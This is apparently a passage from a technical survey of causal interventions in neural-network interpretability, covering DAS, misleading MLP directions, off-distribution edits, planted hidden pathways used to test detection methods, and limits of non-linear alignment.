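| What the edit takes from the source | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
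| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The mixed direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Editing along the mixed direction works as well as editing the third neuron, although it leaves that neuron unchanged. The edit measures the difference between the two inputs at the disconnected neuron and adds half of it to the dormant neuron. The dormant neuron's weight of 2 then restores the full difference in the output. DAS could find this direction as easily as the third neuron, because editing either one gives the source's answer every time.

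Comparing the edit's effect with the effect of patching the whole state doesn't expose the problem here, because the whole state includes the third neuron. The comparison would work if the first two neurons formed a separate component, because swapping both of them gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix reduces their values to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the model's activation. The space of neuron values therefore has at least 2,304 perpendicular directions that have no effect on anything later in the model.

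Makelov and colleagues looked for a misleading direction in the task with Mary and John. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record to copy the other name. The MLP layer in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name position among that layer's neurons and another in the full activation leaving layer 8. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed:

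1 − (log odds after the swap / log odds before it).

At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the full activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
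| The same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The full activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Editing one direction in the MLP layer removed nearly half of the preference, while swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened it. The test sentences used new names and templates, so DAS hadn't merely overfitted to its training sentences.

The main test for this problem, in the second row of the table, is to remove the disconnected part of a direction and check whether the effect remains. Another test compares how strongly the two parts of the direction respond to the feature. In the MLP layer, the disconnected part distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the part that affects the output.

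The direction in the full activation passed both tests. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects where the name-copying heads attend was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is independent support, because the researchers calculated the second direction from the heads' attention, not from how a swap changed the answer.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging a feature. The layer's neurons vary with the feature because its input contains it, even if the layer does nothing useful with it. The layer's output matrix can also write to the direction that the later component reads. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They therefore recommend searching for directions in the full activation passed between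 layers, because everything earlier layers added at that position must pass through it.

The same mechanism may explain why a method called ROME can change a language model's answer about a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store the fact. ROME changes the output matrix of one MLP layer to make the model give a false answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, ROME's change is close to an edit along one direction, and that this edit does almost nothing without its disconnected part. Changing a fact by editing a layer therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact there.

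### Whether the direction is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS reject that label. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that the main test can also reject a correct direction. They apply the test to the third neuron of the small network. The output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap that uses this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so it keeps only 20% of the effect.

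That figure depends on the length of the remainder. The swap formula assumes a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling the remainder would increase the loss, but in this network it restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, because anything that affects the output leaves a remainder along the same line. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one does. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions in the small network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions, and the −8% from swapping the whole layer is separate evidence.

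Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the items right. They note that the other measure can reach 50% without any answer changing, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues prefer that measure because several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably removes half of the preference matters even if changing the answer takes two or three of them.

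The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only return the source's answer. This problem doesn't apply to the name-position experiment, where the researchers tested the direction on new sentences.

The deeper disagreement is about how to describe the network. In the small network, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. The same activations can be described as two opposing signals that cancel or, along different axes, as one disconnected neuron and one dormant neuron. Wu and colleagues accept that a network can have several valid descriptions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, but find it implausible that opposing signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP layer where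 such a direction exists. The experiment with random weights supports their view, because training can't have produced opposing signals in weights it never adjusted.

The two groups agree more on the practical question than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, they changed 70% of answers through the full activation after layer 8 and 4% through the MLP neurons. They concluded that the MLP layer holds hardly any information about name position. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

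### Why mixing two natural states can produce an unnatural one

The misleading edit set the hidden neurons to (3, 2, 1), a state that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) investigates how often edits move activations outside the natural distribution, the range of activations a network produces on ordinary inputs.

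Even a swap between two real inputs can move activations outside their natural distribution. Suppose that the activations for singular subjects fill a circle of radius 1 around their average. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. This is the farthest a swap can land. Grant and colleagues prove that some swaps leave the natural distribution unless its shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because such a box contains every combination of its permitted coordinates.

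The proof covers swaps of single neurons, such as those by Finlayson and colleagues, and also DAS, which makes the same kind of swap after rotating the axes. Copying a whole activation avoids the problem at the edited position because the new activation comes from a real sentence, but that activation may still conflict with those at other positions.

Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on real models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and boundless DAS. With all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from one another. The researchers stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because such differences can be harmless. The change may lie in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, or it may alter only the size of a value when later layers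 depend only on its sign.

A departure is harmful if it produces the predicted answer through a unit that natural inputs never activate. Their example is a network that sorts states with four values (a, b, c, d) into classes A and B. It has three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is above zero. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the B states should turn them into A.

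| State | Values | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit succeeds on both B states. On the first, it works only through u₃, which is inactive on all four natural states. On the second, it works through u₁, which the network also uses for natural A states.

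Grant and colleagues show that the effect disappears if one moves the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and they take this as confirmation that the departure caused the effect. But a mixture of natural states need not behave like any of them. In this example, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either. The same correction would also undo the edit that works through u₁.

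### Penalising unnatural edits

To keep edits closer to the natural distribution, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, they average the natural activations that already have the values the swap should produce. To make "The author near the senators" plural, for example, one would average over sentences where both nouns are plural. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited activation and this average, and the training loss becomes

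L = L_DAS + ε · L_penalty.

They tried this on the price task that Wu and colleagues used for boundless DAS. With a small ε, the edited activations moved closer to natural ones and interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same. In an artificial task with ten classes, they trained DAS using only a version of the penalty limited to the directions that matter for the answer. This reduced the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, and directions learned on one group of classes worked better on another.

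They present the penalty as a first step. It reduces harmless and harmful departures alike and can't guarantee that the edit avoids hidden pathways. Its target is also an average, which, as the example shows, may not be a state that the network handles in the usual way. They also advise testing edits in varied contexts, because an edit that seems harmless in one can change the output in another.

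### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In a real model, nobody knows which edits succeeded for the wrong reason, so there is nothing to check a detection method against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP layer along some direction u and computes

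a = max(0, u·x − t),

where the threshold t is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any of the test prompts. If that largest value is 3 and t is 3.2, the unit stays silent on every prompt, and the model's answers don't change. An edit that pushes u·x to 4 switches the unit on, and the unit can then push the model towards one of the answers.

Liu and Chen ran every edit with the pathways on and with them off. If the edit produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing between "he" and "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". They tested about 1.4 million edits across 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway type.

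Three types of pathway make individual units behave abnormally. The first adds new units, the second drives one existing neuron too hard, and the third spreads the extra drive over 64 neurons. The fourth type is harder to detect because it spreads the drive over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural.

### Measuring distance and clamping later neurons

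Liu and Chen compared how far wrong-mechanism successes and genuine ones lie from natural activations, and found that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer. They used two measures from earlier work, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted through nearby ones. They scored how well each measure separated the two kinds of success using AUC, where a score below 0.5 means that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer. On pronouns, the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models. On agreement, they were 0.20 to 0.47 in GPT-2 and Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.62 in the Pythia models.

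Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the network's decision through a planted pathway, while an edit that works through the network's normal mechanism often has to be larger. If so, a researcher can't assume that an edit uses the normal mechanism just because it stays close to natural activations.

Their own test looks at what happens after the edit. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, they record the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeat the edited run but hold every one of these neurons within its range, which they call clamping. The score is

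(preference with the edit − preference with the edit and clamping) / typical natural preference,

where preference means the log odds of the answer that the edit produced, and negative scores count as zero. If an edit gives "are" a log-odds advantage of 4, clamping reduces this to 1, and the typical advantage is 3, then the score is 1. Unnatural activity in later neurons has supplied as much preference as an ordinary sentence would.

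This test separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 for the three types of pathway with abnormal units, partly because it checks for exactly what those pathways do. When every neuron stayed within its range, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Liu and Chen then moved each layer's activity towards nearby natural patterns before clamping, which can detect unusual combinations. This raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and to 0.85 on agreement in Qwen. On pronouns, it was close to chance, at 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

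### How DAS exploited the planted pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, DAS often learned to use those pathways. For the three types with abnormal units, the table gives the percentage of DAS successes in which the pathways supplied over half of the preference.

| Model | Agreement | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.2–7 | 90–95 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17–26 | 81–91 |
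| Pythia-6.9B | 46–47 | 86–97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47–76 | 95–100 |

On agreement in GPT-2, DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways, a result that Liu and Chen link to the strength of the model's own number signal. In other cases, it often used them instead of the model's own mechanism. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that DAS has found the model's own mechanism, because its loss rewards any route to the intended answer.

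Strong edits can trigger hidden pathways even when they weren't trained to. Liu and Chen also took directions that DAS had learned before they planted anything and multiplied the swap by a random factor between 0.2 and 4. On the agreement task, the pathways with abnormal units then dominated 2% to 24% of the successful edits. Edits that go well beyond natural values, such as the strongest ones in BERT, should therefore be interpreted with caution.

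In GPT-2, researchers penalized unnatural activity in the later MLP layers to discourage distributed alignment search (DAS) from relying on pathways the network does not normally use. On pronouns, the share of successful edits that depended mainly on these pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This is more encouraging than the failure of the distance measures, which consider only the edited activation and not the layers after it.

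The penalty was less effective with restricted DAS, a version barred from using the direction that ordinary DAS finds or the k directions along which activations vary most. If those directions contain the model's real signal, any success must come from other directions. Restricted DAS almost never succeeded on agreement under the penalty. On pronouns, the penalty lowered its success rate from 66% to 17% for one type of pathway, but only from 34.5% to 30% for another. Pathways with abnormal units still dominated in 92% to 100% of the remaining successes.

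### Suspect successes in unmodified models

Experiments with planted pathways show that an edit can succeed through a mechanism the network does not normally use, but they don't measure how often this happens. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways and calculated the share of successful edits that scored above 1. For whole-state patching, average differences and DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and it was zero for every model and method on the agreement task.

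Restricted DAS gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B with k = 1, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This is probably because the real signal extends beyond the directions that the restriction removed. But on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes were suspect with k = 1 (49 of 154) and k = 4 (47 of 155), compared with 2 of 55 with k = 32.

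All the suspect cases in Qwen came from edits at the last word before the verb, where whole-state patching produced no suspect cases. In each one, the edit pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. Restricted DAS with k set to 1 or 4 succeeded on only about 6% of agreement examples, averaged over all the positions and layers that Liu and Chen tested in Qwen, so the suspect cases make up roughly 2% of those attempts. Liu and Chen call them candidates because Qwen has no planted pathway to check them against. Clamping a neuron may also cause later components to compensate, as ablation does, which would distort the score.

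The low figures for ordinary edits are good evidence that standard edits for agreement don't depend on individual neurons leaving their usual range, but they can't rule out an unnatural combination of normal activations. In models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved abnormal units, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a hidden route through attention or through another word.

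### Aligning any network with any algorithm

All these edits move activations along straight directions. Some researchers also allow curved paths, and a non-linear version of DAS had the highest scores on the questions about cities. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the shape is unrestricted, a successful alignment between a network and a causal model provides no information about the network.

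One version of DAS allows any invertible function in place of the rotation. Under five assumptions, such a function can provably match any algorithm for a task to any network.

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
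- The network solves the task.

If every sentence has its own activation, the matching function can use the activation to identify the sentence and assign coordinates to the subject's number, whether or not the network computes that number. A swap then produces a new combination of coordinates. If the combination belongs to a real sentence, the network already gives the right verb. If it doesn't, the function can convert it into any activation that leads to the right verb, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the function performed.

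Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but not universal. They prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the task where a small network compares two pairs of objects, ordinary DAS became much less accurate by the third layer, which seems to show where the network computes the comparison. With a flexible non-linear function, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it still reached over 80% in networks with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, accuracy with this function reached 100% in untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task,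 so the alignment can succeed even when the last assumption fails.

The theorem shows only that a matching function exists, and a researcher still has to learn it from examples. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the learned function on names that hadn't appeared in training, and it failed. They conclude that generalisation should be central to such studies. In another experiment, no function they tried could match the small network to an algorithm that copies its first input, apparently because none was flexible enough.

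Researchers usually guard against this by requiring the function to be linear. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear DAS roughly followed the model's own accuracy as training progressed, while an eight-layer non-linear function was nearly perfect from the start. The linear results therefore look more like facts about the model than the non-linear ones do. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that linear DAS sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

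The restriction is sound only if networks store features linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks trained on artificial tasks do. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for grammatical number in a language model, where edits along straight directions have worked well. But linearity doesn't guarantee that an edit is faithful, since the misleading direction in the three-neuron network is also linear.

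*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and a causal model agree under every matching intervention, this does not establish where the network represents each variable. Establishing that also requires assigning each variable its own separate part of the network.

### Which of these problems also affect ablation

Disabling one neuron at a time avoids the misleading direction in the three-neuron network. With an input of 1, setting the first or second neuron to zero leaves the output at 1, and setting the third to zero changes it to 0, which correctly identifies the third neuron as the one the network uses. Swapping whole neurons is just as safe here, because it cannot move a value from the first neuron to the second, whichever neurons are swapped.

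Erasing a direction can cause the same problem. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the state (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output becomes −1 + 1 = 0, the same as if the third neuron had been disabled, although the edit does not change that neuron. The problem therefore comes from editing along an arbitrary direction, whether the edit removes a value or replaces it. Methods such as mean projection are less prone to it than DAS because they choose the direction from differences between activations, without searching for an effect on the output. In the small network, the difference between the activations for any two inputs lies along (1, 0, 1), which has no dormant component.

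Li and Janson's results on zeroing suggest that leaving the natural distribution is at least as serious a problem for ablation. Replacing several neurons' activations with their averages can also create a combination that never occurs naturally. In the example with classes A and B, replacing an A state with the average A state makes the network answer B, even though the average is taken only over A states.

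An ablation that disturbs the network in an unnatural way usually makes a component look more important than it is. A counterfactual edit that works through a mechanism the network does not normally use produces exactly the answer the hypothesis predicted, so it wrongly appears to support the hypothesis. An arbitrary disturbance would almost never activate such a mechanism, but training an edit to produce the predicted answer can make it use one.

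Ablating single neurons does not require fitting a function, so the theorem about non-linear functions has no counterpart for this method. However, the method misses any feature that the network spreads across multiple neurons.
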